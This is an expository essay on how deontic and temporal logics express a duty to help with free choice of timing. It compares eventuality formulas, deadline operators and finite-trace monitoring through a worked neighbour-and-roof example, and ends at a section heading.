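# Deadlines in Deontic Logic and the Freedom to Choose When to Help

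## The duty to help, the choice of when, and the logic of time

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Logicians use it to write norms as formulas and work out what follows from them, for example whether two rules conflict or whether somebody has broken one. Temporal logic does the same for statements about time, such as "the door will open at some point" or "the alarm never rings". Many norms need both because they say what someone must do and by when. A tenant has to pay by the first of the month, and a reader has to return a library book within three weeks. Without a way to express time, logicians cannot distinguish a reader who returns the book on time from one who returns it late.

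These tools fit moral duties less well than they fit leases. Most people think they ought to help others, and most also think the helper has some say in when. Suppose Vera's neighbour has a hole in the roof, and Vera could help mend it on any of several days. She does not have to help on any particular day, so she does nothing wrong by letting Monday pass, or Tuesday. But if she never helps, she has done something wrong, even though it is hard to say on which day.

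A logician can write down Vera's duty in two obvious ways: she ought to help eventually, or she ought to help before a deadline. The first leaves her free to choose the day but seems to let her put off helping for ever. The second prevents this but needs a date, which the duty to help one's neighbours does not specify.

### Duties that leave room

Philosophers call a duty like Vera's an *imperfect duty*. It binds her but does not fix which acts fulfil it, when, or for whom. A *perfect duty*, such as the duty to repay a loan, fixes much more. Hugo Grotius introduced the distinction in the seventeenth century, though most later authors start from Immanuel Kant. *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations* (Salam 2014) counts twelve ways in which Kant draws it, not all of them consistent with one another. The one relevant here concerns *latitude*, the choice that a duty leaves to the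 person who has it. Kant wrote in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:393, by volume and page of the standard German edition) that the duty to give up some of one's own welfare for the sake of others has in it "a latitude for doing more or less". Kant's readers disagree about how far this latitude goes, and *Kant on Imperfect Duties* (Galvin 2025) defends one of the more generous readings.

That famous remark concerns amount. A few pages earlier, at 6:390, Kant leaves open how one is to act and how much one is to do. Neither passage mentions time. Kant does mention it in his lectures on ethics, where, as Salam quotes them, he describes strict laws as those which settle "whether, when and how much needs to be done", with buying and selling as his example. Wide laws settle only the nature of the obligation and leave latitude in carrying it out. This implies that the helper, unlike the buyer, may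 choose when to act. The textual evidence for this choice is slight, though a fair amount of the logic discussed later depends on it. Later philosophers nevertheless take the choice for granted. Schroeder (2013) writes in *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence* that the duty to be merciful does not specify exactly when or to whom we should show mercy.

A duty to help can leave a person free to choose when to help, whom to help, how much to do, and by what means. These four kinds of latitude vary independently. Someone who gives to charity usually has all four, while a wedding guest can choose the present but not the date. Vera, by contrast, can choose only the day, because the neighbour and the job are settled, which makes her case a good test for logics of time.

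Being free to choose the day does not make a duty imperfect. Roderick Chisholm observed that even someone who owes ten dollars can choose whether to pay in cash or by cheque, with one ten or two fives, and with the note face up or face down. Similarly, someone who must repay a loan by Friday may do so on Tuesday. If all duties allow some latitude, something else must distinguish beneficence. Salam reports Thomas Hill's answer, that an imperfect duty lets a person knowingly pass over an occasion for helping simply because she would rather do something else, provided she is ready to help on other occasions. By contrast, nobody may lie today on the grounds that they are ready to be truthful next week. Salam amends Hill's view by limiting this freedom to some occasions, as the example of the drowning child below will show.

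The opposite worry is that a duty that leaves this much latitude is not a duty at all. Schroeder argues that a requirement must have a definite lower limit. If one may give less than any sum of money, however small, one need not give anything. But if there is a sum below which one may not go, the duty is to give that sum, and there is no latitude.

Schroeder asks about money, but the same questions apply to days. We can ask whether Vera may wait beyond Monday, then whether she may wait beyond Tuesday, and so on. If she may always wait another day, it is hard to see what she has a duty to do. If there is a last day, her duty is to help by that day. This result is better for days than for dollars, because a duty to help by Friday still leaves her five days to choose from.

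She then has a duty to help on Monday or Tuesday or Wednesday or Thursday or Friday. Schroeder counts such "disjunctive" accounts, together with accounts that require a quota of helpful acts, as the most popular theories of imperfect duty. The standing objection, due to Michael Stocker, is again Chisholm's point that any duty is a long list of alternatives if one describes it finely enough. Portmore, in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, goes further and classes a duty to do at least one of several acts as a perfect duty. On Portmore's view, the imperfect duty is to have helping those in need as an end that shapes one's life, and a perfect duty to take enough of the opportunities that arise follows from it. If Portmore is right, a logic of deadlines may describe very well what Vera must do this week without describing the imperfect duty of beneficence behind that requirement.

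### When help cannot wait

The freedom to choose the day has an obvious limit. Schroeder uses two cases that Peter Singer made famous. In Rescue, you walk past a child drowning in a shallow pond. You can pull the child out without danger to yourself, but doing so will ruin a $250 suit. In Aid, people are starving on the other side of the world, and a $250 cheque would bring one of them lasting relief. Singer holds that the two duties are equally strong. People who believe in imperfect duties generally think that you must save the child but need not give away every spare $250 you earn.

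Igneski and Salam classify the rescue differently. Igneski's *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* separates a perfect duty to rescue, which demands a particular act, from an imperfect duty to adopt the end of helping the needy. Salam finds that Kant, apart from one passing remark in the lectures, works with a single imperfect duty that covers both rescue and helping the needy. The difference hardly matters for timing, since neither view lets the passer-by postpone the rescue. Pinheiro Walla (2015) writes in *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* that in such circumstances "latitude shrinks away".

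For Salam, an emergency removes only one excuse for not helping, which is that you are willing to help on other occasions. A person in distress does not always have a claim on everyone nearby. Someone else may already be doing all that anyone can, or you may be busy helping another casualty.

A person can also act promptly on a duty and still wrongly fail to help. In *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?*, Sticker (2019) imagines a violinist who sees the drowning child and plays a dirge as practice, to fulfil her duty to develop her talents. In a variant, she hurries past the pond because a friend needs help moving a piano. In both versions she acts on a duty promptly and without regard for her own comfort, and in the second she is even helping somebody. Sticker explains what has gone wrong by arguing that distress is part of the ground of the duty of beneficence. We want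 a world in which people help because any of us may end up in need, so need should also guide how we apply the duty.

Another question is what one owes after having helped. Sticker quotes an objection from Brad Hooker, who imagines that he saved a life this morning and can now save another without sacrificing anything. Surely, he says, the first rescue does not make the second optional. Most readers will agree, but the principle must have a limit. Portmore adapts a case in which hundreds of shallow ponds surround your home and your place of work, each with a drowning child in it. Each rescue costs $200, and another child replaces every one who drowns or whom you save. No single rescue here is a golden opportunity, as it was when there was one pond and one child. Portmore concludes that you must take a sufficient number of the chances. Helping once therefore does not end the duty, but you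 need not help on every later occasion.

### Moments, histories and operators

To put any of this into formulas one first needs a picture of time. The simplest cuts it into separate steps, as computer scientists generally do. Each step is a *moment*, and for Vera a day will serve. A *history* is one complete course of events, moment by moment: m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on without end. (Logicians also say path, trace or branch.) Letters such as p and q, or words such as "help" and "rain", stand for statements that are true at some moments and false at others. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and → means "if … then". Four operators then do the work of tenses. At a moment mᵢ of a history,

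- X p ("next") is true when p is true at mᵢ₊₁;
- F p ("eventually") is true when p is true at mᵢ or at some later moment;
- G p ("always") is true when p is true at mᵢ and at every later moment;
- p U q ("until") is true when q is true at mᵢ or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment from mᵢ up to, but not including, the first at which q is.

G p is the same as ¬F¬p, since p always holds if its opposite never does. "Eventually" also obeys the law F p = p ∨ X F p, which means that either p happens now or tomorrow it will still be true that p will happen eventually. If Vera does nothing on Monday, then on Tuesday she faces the same formula, which contains nothing to show that a day has passed.

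Combining the operators gives G F help, which means that at every moment Vera helps then or later, so on an endless history she helps infinitely often. One day of helping on the roof is enough to make F help true on Monday, but not G F help. Expressing a deadline requires the operator U ("until"). The formula ¬rain U help is true when Vera helps and no rain falls before she does.

The logics described so far consider only one history at a time and are called logics of *linear time*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* contrasts them with models in which time is shaped like a tree, with a single past and several possible futures. In this *branching time*, an operator can be preceded by A, for "on all histories from this moment", or E, for "on some history from this moment". On Monday morning E F help is true, since Vera can help, and A F help is false, since she can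 also refuse. Linear-time logic cannot express this sort of claim. Hillel Wayne's *Safety and Liveness Properties* gives the example of a die that might come up six, which is a statement about possibility, not about what any one sequence of throws contains. Similarly, saying on Monday that Vera can choose the day means that there is a history on which she goes round today and another on which she goes later.

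The obligation operator O turns a statement into a norm. O p means that p ought to be the case, and on the usual reading it is true when p holds in every course of events that complies with the norms in force. The order of the signs matters. O F help means that Vera ought to help at some time. F O help means that a time will come at which she ought to help, and it could be true today of a duty that will only begin next year. Vera's freedom on Monday then looks like this:

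O F help ∧ ¬O help

She ought to help at some time, and it is not the case that she ought to help now. These claims are consistent because she can comply with the first without helping now.

The formula doesn't show when she would have gone wrong. Some logicians therefore add a special proposition, Viol, which is true at the moments when the agent has breached an obligation. An obligation then becomes a statement about histories, roughly that Viol is true at some point in every history where the agent does not do as she ought. A ban on walking on the grass is easy to handle, because Viol becomes true when Vera steps on it. An *achievement obligation*, which is an obligation to bring something about at least once, is harder, because if Vera hasn't helped by a given day, she may still help later. A *deadline obligation* avoids this problem by adding a second condition, such as the rain, and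 requiring the help no later than when that condition first occurs. If nothing the agent does could ever make Viol true, the obligation is *void* and rules out no conduct.

### Liveness and safety

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to state what a correct program must do, and their terms for it are more precise than the philosophers'. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates them with traffic lights. The lights must never be green in both directions at once, which is a *safety* property, meaning that some bad thing never happens. A red light must also turn green eventually, which is a *liveness* property, meaning that some good thing does happen. Anyone can see when both directions are green, but a driver at a light that has been red for a very long time cannot tell whether it is slow or broken.

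Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite histories, the ones that have the property. Let σ be an infinite history and σᵢ its first i moments, let α be any finite stretch of events, and let β be any infinite continuation. Then

- P is a safety property when, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that no continuation β puts σᵢβ back into P;
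- P is a liveness property when, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A breach of a safety property happens at some identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it, whereas a liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of events. Never stepping on the grass is a safety property. F help is a liveness property, because however many idle days have gone by, a history on which Vera helps tomorrow still makes it true. This does not settle whether anyone can violate an obligation to help eventually, because an obligation depends on what the agent can still bring about. Alpern and Schneider's definition covers every continuation that one could write down, regardless of whether the neighbour has meanwhile moved away.

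Many useful properties are neither purely safety nor purely liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example, and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In Vera's case, ¬rain U help combines the safety property that no rain falls before she has helped with the liveness property that she eventually helps. If rain is certain to come, the safety property is enough, because Vera will violate it if she hasn't helped when the first drops fall. If it might never rain, the deadline might never arrive, and Vera could stay idle forever without violating the safety property, so the liveness property is needed to require her to help.

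A calendar date is the surest deadline, because time passes whatever anyone does. This is also why a demand for a response within a certain time has many of the marks of safety, whereas a demand for a response "eventually" is a classic liveness property, as Henzinger (1992) points out in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*. If Vera must help by Friday, she can break that rule by doing nothing. The newsletter Computer Things gives the rule of thumb that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, since it never does anything bad, but this holds only for rules like keeping off the grass, not for rules with a deadline like Vera's.

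In ordinary life, "eventually" probably implies more of a time limit than its formula does. Hillel Wayne writes of "implicit timescales" and gives the example of a message to a friend about brunch, which is useless if it arrives ten days later. People who tell Vera that she should help her neighbour some time don't mean in the year 2080. But they haven't named a day either, so a logician who specifies one adds something to what they said.

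### Five days and six histories

A small version of Vera's case lets us compare formulas. She can help her neighbour mend the roof on any day from Monday to Friday, and one day's work is enough. Rain on Friday night will ruin the house if the roof still has a hole. There are six possible histories when sorted by the first day she helps, including one in which she never does.

| History | First help | Idle days before it | After Friday night |
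|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Monday | 0 | house dry |
| h₂ | Tuesday | 1 | house dry |
| h₃ | Wednesday | 2 | house dry |
| h₄ | Thursday | 3 | house dry |
| h₅ | Friday | 4 | house dry |
| h₆ | never | all five | house in ruins |

On Monday morning all six histories are open. Each day that Vera does nothing closes one of them, so if she has not acted by Friday morning, only h₅ and h₆ remain. By Friday night, either the roof is sound or she is on h₆. She could still help in other ways on Saturday, such as by giving the neighbour somewhere to sleep, but that help is not part of the six histories.

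Evaluated on Monday, the two ways of writing the duty, F help and ¬rain U help, are both true on h₁ to h₅ and false on h₆, so either can be used to determine which courses of events are acceptable. They differ over when Vera breaches the duty on h₆. ¬rain U help places the breach on Friday night, while F help gives no day. A reader can infer the day from the story, since there will be no roof to mend after the rain, but not from F help alone. If the hole were instead over the garden shed and the neighbour could live with it indefinitely, the story would give no day either, and every morning Vera could still fulfil the duty later, just as she could on Monday.

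### Four tests

The logics and systems in the following sections were built for many purposes, and few were designed with beneficence in mind. To compare them, this report uses four tests of its own, given below and based on how philosophers describe the duty to help.

1. Free timing: if Vera waits, and there is still a suitable day to come, her waiting is no breach.
2. No endless postponement: a history on which she never helps contains a breach, at a moment that one can name.
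3. A duty that outlasts one act: having helped once does not release her for good.
4. No free timing in an emergency: when the need cannot wait, neither may she.

In the six histories, free timing means that Viol is false on every idle day of h₂, h₃, h₄ and h₅. This is the latitude over "when" in Kant's lectures. The ban on endless postponement means that Viol is true at some identifiable point on h₆. This ban is the temporal counterpart of Schroeder's demand that a duty have a definite lower limit. It is easy to meet either requirement alone but difficult to meet both. A logic with no obligations gives Vera complete freedom of timing, and a rule that she must help at the first opportunity makes postponement impossible.

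The week with the roof is too short to show whether a duty outlasts one act. If the neighbour across the road needs a lift to the hospital the following month, and Vera replies that she has already done her helping, Hill's proviso about being ready to act on other occasions counts against her, and so does Hooker's second rescue. The formula F help does not, because a single Monday on the roof satisfies it permanently. One repair, G F help, requires her to go on helping from time to time, whether or not anybody is in need. Another, G (need → F help), requires only that whenever there is a need, some help comes then or later. Under this second formula, Vera can still pass over an occasion, and one later act of help can meet the requirement for several earlier needs. Neither formula captures Portmore's "sufficient number" of opportunities, because both allow her acts of help to be as far apart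 as she likes.

In the emergency case, the rain comes on Monday night, and only h₁ of the six histories saves the house. A formula with the rain as its deadline gives the right result without any additions, because Monday is now both the first and the last suitable day, so Vera is no longer free to wait. A formula with Friday as its deadline still allows her to wait until the end of the week, when the house is already lost. Even the better formula depends on what "help" stands for. If it stands for helping anybody, Vera can comply by spending Monday moving a friend's piano, even though the house is then lost.

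## An obligation to help eventually, with no deadline

Under the formula O F help, Vera may help whenever she chooses, but it is hard to know what to tell her if she keeps doing nothing.

Jan Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, argues that formulas of this form do not express obligations. His example is a person who ought to stop smoking. If a logician writes this as O F stop-smoking, the smoker can always answer a reproach by saying that he will stop later. Broersen takes it as a basic assumption of deontic logic that people can violate norms, and he expects most of his colleagues to agree that an obligation nobody could violate is not an obligation. The smoker's obligation therefore needs a further condition, such as a deadline, and he violates the obligation if he has not stopped when that condition occurs. Later in the paper, Broersen applies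 his own deadline operator to a man who ought to go to his neighbours' aid, and calls obligations of the form O F help "vulnerable for indefinite deferral".

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, make the same point with the example of a shop. A seller ought to give a receipt to any buyer who has paid. Without a time limit, she can always say that she will do it later, and the buyer can never point to a moment at which the seller broke the norm. They also worry that agents without a deadline may lack the motivation to do what they ought to do.

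### No day on which Vera goes wrong

It is slightly loose to say that nobody can violate O F help, because Vera can fail to help. Suppose the neighbour can live with the hole in the shed roof indefinitely, the days never end, and Vera, the neighbour and the shed all last for ever. As before, hₙ is the history on which Vera first helps on day n, but there is now one such history for every number n. On h₆, for example, she waits until Saturday. Let h∞ be the history on which she never helps. F help is true on every hₙ and false on h∞, so only h∞ falls short of the duty, and there is no day on which it does so.

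| Evening of an idle | Histories still open | Next chance to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | h₂, h₃, h₄, … and h∞ | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | h₃, h₄, h₅, … and h∞ | Wednesday |
| Friday | h₆, h₇, h₈, … and h∞ | Saturday |
| day n | hₙ₊₁, hₙ₊₂, … and h∞ | day n + 1 |

In the leaking house example, because of the rain, Vera had only one history left by Friday night if she had done nothing. Here, infinitely many histories on which she complies are still open every evening. Her behaviour so far cannot show that she is on h∞, because the first n days of h∞ are the same as those of hₙ₊₁.

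Suppose a logician still wants Viol to be true somewhere on h∞, say on day 40, because of what Vera has done by then. Up to day 40 she acts exactly as she does on h₄₁, so Viol must also be true on day 40 of h₄₁. But on h₄₁ she helps the next morning, and free timing requires that her waiting was no breach. The same reasoning applies to every other day. This argument goes further than Broersen's because it is not specific to O F help. Where suitable days never run out, no rule that depends only on the past can allow free timing and also forbid endless postponement. A rule that depends on the future could do both, for instance by making Viol true on the Monday of h∞ because Vera is never going to help. But then nobody, including Vera, could find out on Monday whether she had done wrong.

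The truth of F help doesn't depend on the past. Alpern and Schneider describe a stricter kind of liveness property, *absolute* liveness, which a history never loses when a finite stretch of events is added in front. F help is of this kind, since adding ten idle years before a helpful afternoon doesn't make it false. G (need → F help) is not, because its truth also depends on when need arises. A history without need or help satisfies it, but no longer does if we add a day of unanswered need at the beginning.

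Broersen concludes that obligations without a deadline have no influence on what an agent decides. This seems too strong. If Vera resolves on Monday never to help, her resolution conflicts with O F help, even though none of her idle days does. Philosophers who think that beneficence is a duty to adopt an end might say that the fault lies in her plan rather than in any one day. But Vera can also reach h∞ without such a plan, by sincerely deciding each morning to help tomorrow.

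The smoker's excuse also assumes that he still has the obligation whenever he gives it. Not every logic guarantees this. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a study of the obligations of autonomous vehicles, defines an agent's obligations at a moment as whatever all the best histories open at that moment have in common. The best histories can change from one moment to the next, so an agent may have an obligation to achieve something eventually, not achieve it now, and lose the obligation at the next moment even though the agent could still achieve it then. In such a logic, if Vera does nothing on Monday, she might have no duty at all on Tuesday, which is a worse result than the one Broersen complains of.

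### Burning the book

One objection Broersen raises to his own argument is that engineers routinely write obligations without deadlines. The designer of a software agent might specify that it ought to divide its deliberation fairly among its goals, and a bad design can breach this obligation even though the obligation mentions no date. Broersen replies that such an obligation concerns the design. The agent cannot choose to have another design, so the obligation plays no part in its decisions. The designer can also study the program and prove that it would neglect some goal for ever, whereas Vera's neighbour has only the days so far to go on.

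The other objection is harder to put aside. Somebody who ought to shake hands with President Bush some day can make sure that he never does by cutting off his own hands. Somebody who ought to return a library book some day can burn it. Neither obligation has a deadline, but there is a definite moment at which each person breaks it. (In a footnote Broersen considers a borrower who can reproduce exactly the same book, and concludes that in that case burning it did not make compliance impossible.)

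He accepts the objection as valid and makes two replies. The first is that a smoker cannot destroy his own ability to stop smoking, so at least some obligations need a deadline. The second is that it would be "contrived" to read "return the book some day" as only a ban on destroying the book. The second reply is better, because a borrower who keeps the book safe at home for sixty years has not done what the library asked. The first overlooks the smoker's death. Whether a dead man has stopped smoking is partly a question of words, but if he hasn't, his death makes stopping impossible, just as burning the book makes returning it impossible.

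### One neighbour, or anyone in need

The two examples suggest a division among duties to help, although Broersen does not draw it. Suppose Vera ought to help one particular neighbour some day. The neighbour is mortal, and if she dies without Vera's help, no history on which Vera complies remains open, so Vera breaches the duty on the day of the death. Alpern and Schneider accompany their definition of liveness with Cicero's saying that while there's life there's hope. The saying applies literally to a duty to help one person, which can be fulfilled as long as that person is alive.

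Unlike in the library book case, Vera has done nothing to make her duty impossible to fulfil. The neighbour might die in a road accident on Tuesday, with no rain expected and the rest of the week still to come. F help is then permanently false, and on a strict reading Vera has breached her duty, although she was free to wait and had every reason to think she could help later. One could say instead that the duty has lapsed through nobody's fault. The formula gives no reason to prefer either verdict. A deadline such as the rain works better because Vera can see it coming and act before it, which she cannot do with a death she could not foresee.

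Now suppose that Vera ought to help someone in need, whoever it may be. When the neighbour dies, she can still help others, and when they die, more people will need help. Her duty now resembles the smoker's, and as long as she lives and people need help, nothing that happens to any one of them puts her in breach. This is also closer to beneficence as philosophers describe it. But under O F help, the freedom to choose whom to help makes the freedom to choose when more of a problem, because it removes the rough time limit that one person's lifespan would set.

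The result of the emergency test depends on the same difference. When the house will be lost on Monday night, O F help requires Vera to act that day if her duty is to mend that roof, but not if she may choose whom to help.

### Keeping help possible

For the library book, Broersen also suggests stipulating that an obligation to achieve something brings with it an obligation to keep that achievement possible. Burning the book then breaches the second obligation at once. It is hard to imagine how the smoker could breach it, since he would have to make it impossible for himself to stop.

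Branching-time logic can express the two requirements separately. The formula A F help means that Vera helps on every history. The formula A G E F help means that at every moment of every history there is still some continuation on which she helps. With the shed on Monday morning, the first is false because h∞ is among the open histories. The second is true because even on h∞ she can always still help the next day. A norm requiring the first therefore excludes h∞, but a norm requiring only the second lets her put off helping for ever, provided that she remains able to help.

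The second norm has content, but it forbids making help impossible, which is a different wrong from not helping. Vera breaches it on an identifiable day if she sells her only ladder, emigrates, or quarrels so badly with the neighbour that she can no longer set foot in the garden. In this respect it is a safety property, and it forbids conduct that O F help alone does not easily rule out. It should apply only until she has helped, since she cannot mend a roof that is already sound.

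In the week with the rain, the two norms are similar in effect. On h₆ the chance to mend the roof disappears on Friday night. If letting a chance expire counts as failing to keep it open, Vera breaches the second norm at that point, just as she would breach a deadline. But this breach depends on the rain, and no similar event creates a deadline in the case of the shed.

Zhu and De Giacomo (2023), in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights*, build a similar distinction into the planning of robots. Their *duties* are tasks that a robot must accomplish. Their *rights* are tasks that it must remain able to accomplish, if it decides to, while it carries out its duties. In their example a cleaning robot works in a circular hallway with a charging station near the entrance. Its duty is to clean room A and it has a right to a full battery:

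- duty: F (room A is free of dust ∧ the robot is out of room A)
- right: F (the battery is full)

The robot can reach room A in either direction and clean it, but it will have enough power left afterwards to return to the charging station only if it goes past the station on the way. Both routes fulfil the duty, but only the route past the station respects the right.

The definition is stronger than E F because it requires that, after every finite stretch of the robot's activity, there is a strategy that accomplishes the duty and the right together whatever the environment does. By this standard, Vera can help only if she has a way to do so that succeeds whether or not the neighbour is in and the weather holds. The robot may still take the first route every day and never recharge without doing anything wrong. If we classed helping as one of Vera's rights in this sense, she would always be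 able to help but would never have to. Zhu and De Giacomo leave the exact connection with deontic logic to future work, so the application to beneficence is an inference from their definitions.

### Records that end

Zhu and De Giacomo argue that an intelligent agent works on a task for a finite number of steps, though nobody has to fix the number in advance. They therefore use linear temporal logic on *finite* traces. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi set out this logic in 2013, and recent work such as *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) still uses it. The syntax is the same as before, but a history is now a sequence m₀, m₁, …, mₙ₋₁ with a last moment. F p is true at mᵢ when p is true at some mⱼ with i ≤ j ≤ n − 1.

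With this small change, F help can fail at a definite point. If the record ends on Friday and Vera has not helped by then, F help is false on Friday night because the record has no later day on which she could help. The end of the record acts as a deadline even though the formula doesn't mention one.

In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) write monitors that check a running business process against rules and return one of four verdicts. A rule is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if no continuation could change the verdict, and temporarily satisfied or temporarily violated if some continuation could. For Vera's record, the rule F help starts out temporarily violated and stays that way until she helps, when it becomes permanently satisfied. It can't become permanently violated while the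 record is still running, because she could still help on a later day. If she never helps, the violation becomes permanent when the record ends.

A "temporary violation" in this sense is not yet a breach. If it were, Vera would be in breach on Monday of h₅ and could not choose the day. Only the permanent verdict can correspond to Viol, and for F help that verdict depends entirely on who closes the record and when. When a firm closes a customer's file, a seller who never gave a receipt is plainly at fault, but beneficence has no such file. If the record covers a week, F help means "by Friday". If it covers Vera's life, she may wait until her deathbed, and any breach comes too late for her to make up for it. Choosing the length of the record therefore sets a deadline that does not appear in the formula.

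G F help, another formula from the five-day example, works even worse on finite records. It was meant to keep the duty in force after one act of help. But as *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) notes, when a history has a last moment, "always eventually" and "eventually always" formulas are both true exactly when the condition holds at that moment. Vera therefore fails if she helps every day from Monday to Thursday and rests on Friday, but passes if she helps only on Friday. Alpern and Schneider handle a program that stops by repeating its final state forever, which has the same effect.

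### Eventually, in working systems

Some people who write obligations for computers don't give them a deadline. In *Event Systems and Access Control*, a paper from the same year as Broersen's, Méry and Merz consider who may, must and must not do what in an information system. Their running example is a bank's loan system, in which a client is obliged to pay instalments as long as money is due. They first consider reading this obligation as a ban on doing anything else in the meantime. They reject that reading because a computer user who ought to change his password has to log in first, and the ban would stop him from doing so.

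They propose instead to read obligations, "in a first approximation", as liveness properties. On the *strict* reading, whenever the condition for the obligation holds, the required event happens then or later, written here as G (due → F pay). On the *weak* reading, the obligation also ends if the condition stops holding for some other reason. They prefer the weak reading for the loan because a client may clear the debt with an extra payment instead of the usual instalments.

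An assumption of *weak fairness* prevents a client from putting off the instalment for ever. It excludes any run of the system on which a condition remains true from some point on and the corresponding event never happens. Méry and Merz attach this assumption to the payment of instalments, but not to taking out a loan or making extra payments. In effect they remove h∞ from the model. This is a reasonable way to prove that a design works, and it fits Broersen's category of obligations that serve as specifications, but a bank can't use it to determine whether a particular client is in default today. Méry and Merz acknowledge that their reading may be too abstract for some applications, where a real-time deadline, such as payment before the end of the month, would be more natural. They leave such deadlines out.

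A fairness assumption would take for granted that Vera is not someone who leaves a hole in a roof for ever, which is what the duty was meant to ensure. A further drawback of the weak reading is that it ends her obligation once the hole is gone, however that happens. This is right if another neighbour has mended it, but the obligation also ends without a breach if the house has collapsed.

Program verifiers have a stricter technique, which replaces the assumption with a count. *Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks* (2023) gives every obligation to act eventually a measure, which must decrease with each method call or loop iteration that begins while the obligation is outstanding. The measure comes from a well-founded order, meaning one in which nothing can decrease forever, such as the whole numbers from zero upwards. The program must therefore discharge the obligation after finitely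 many steps. Vera could do the same by writing down how many more days she will wait and subtracting one each evening. She could still choose when to help before the count ran out, but she would have set herself a deadline, and the technique doesn't limit how distant that deadline can be.

Even defenders of temporal logic concede that people seldom mean "eventually" with no time limit. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply to an argument that the logic cannot express real norms. They discuss an example in which one act must be followed by another that makes up for it, and remark that in real life the second would have some time limit, such as having to occur by the next state.

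A time limit does not help if someone can keep moving it. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk describe a teacher who tells the children to be back in the classroom within ten minutes and later repeats the instruction, which cancels the first deadline and sets a new one. If she kept doing this, the children would never have to come in. They therefore require every chain of postponements to be finite. Strictly speaking, this brings the original difficulty back for the teacher, because after any number of announcements she can still say that the next one will be the last.

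## An obligation to help before a deadline: the branching-time operator of 2004

With a deadline, there is a day on which Vera's neighbour can tell her that she has broken her duty. It then matters how much choice she keeps before that day. In *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004) defined a branching-time operator for such duties, O(ρ ≤ δ), which means that ρ ought to come about no later than δ.

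### Library books and agendas

Logicians had put deadlines into obligations well before 2004, mostly with information systems in mind. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, use the example of a library:

[borrow(p, b)] O(return(p, b)) ≤ 3 weeks

The square brackets come from dynamic logic, a logic of actions, in which [α] p means that p holds after the action α. The formula therefore means that after person p borrows book b, p ought to return it within three weeks. A library cannot control its borrowers, so its database must be able to record a late book as a breach. A proposition like Viol becomes true when p fails to return the book, and a second rule then imposes a $2 fine.

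Deontic dynamic logic could at first express only immediate obligations. Frank Dignum and several co-authors extended it during the 1990s. In *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines*, Dignum and Kuiper (1997) imagine a software agent that keeps checking its agenda to decide what to do next. An agenda entry can require an action immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline, or periodically. *Governing Governance* (2017), a thesis on formal models of institutions, expresses an immediate duty as O(α < ρ < now + 1), which means that once α has happened, ρ has to follow before the next state. Replacing "now + 1" with a condition δ gives a duty with a deadline.

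An immediate duty permits Vera only h₁, the history on which she helps on Monday. A duty to help as soon as possible lets her wait until Wednesday if her ladder is away until then, but if nothing prevents her from helping on Monday, she is in breach by that evening. Only the duty with a deadline lets her choose among the five days. A periodic duty raises the separate question of how often she must help.

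These logics used discrete steps of time. Dignum and Kuiper (1998) moved to continuous time in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic* and found that the old definitions no longer worked. In *Meeting the Deadline*, a companion to their 2004 paper, Dignum, Broersen and colleagues mention one of the complications, which is that an action in continuous time must have a duration. The logic can then place the violation before the deadline, at the point where it becomes impossible to finish in time. If the roof takes six hours and the deadline is midnight on Friday, Vera has already failed just after six in the evening if she hasn't started.

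Both later papers keep to discrete time. They drop clock times and treat the deadline as an ordinary proposition, such as "Friday" or "rain".

### Friday as the deadline

O(ρ ≤ δ) is true at a moment m₀ when every history m₀, m₁, m₂, … that starts there meets this condition for every j:

if δ is true at mⱼ, and ρ is false at every mᵢ with 0 ≤ i ≤ j, then Viol is true at mⱼ.

In other words, if the deadline arrives and ρ has not happened by then, there is a violation at the deadline. The same operator can be written as a formula of ordinary branching-time logic:

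O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

On every history where the deadline arrives with ρ still undone, there is a violation. Unlike the U introduced earlier, the U used here requires the left side to still be true at the moment when the right side becomes true. This matters for h₅, because under the earlier meaning only help given before Friday would count, and Vera would be in breach even if she mended the roof on Friday itself.

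Let ρ be help and δ be this particular Friday. We start on Sunday evening, when all six histories are open. The table shows where the formula requires a violation at the deadline, with two earlier deadlines for comparison.

| History | First help | Deadline Monday | Deadline Wednesday | Deadline Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Monday | none | none | none |
| h₂ | Tuesday | Viol | none | none |
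| h₃ | Wednesday | Viol | none | none |
| h₄ | Thursday | Viol | Viol | none |
| h₅ | Friday | Viol | Viol | none |
| h₆ | never | Viol | Viol | Viol |

Suppose that the only violation is on the Friday of h₆. Then O(help ≤ Friday) is true on Sunday evening. O(help ≤ Monday) is false, because on h₂ Monday passes with neither help nor a violation. Vera therefore ought to help by Friday but need not help by Monday. O F help ∧ ¬O help expressed the same freedom, but it did not specify the day on which h₆ goes wrong. If the rain is due on Monday night instead, the Monday column applies and only h₁ is free of violation, as the emergency test requires.

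The operator doesn't fully guarantee free timing, however. It requires Viol on the Friday of h₆ but does not exclude it anywhere else. O(help ≤ Friday) is still true in a model where Viol is also true, for no reason, on the Tuesday of h₃. Vera's freedom to wait until Wednesday therefore depends on the further assumption that Viol is true only when some duty has been breached.

### Two jobs by the same day

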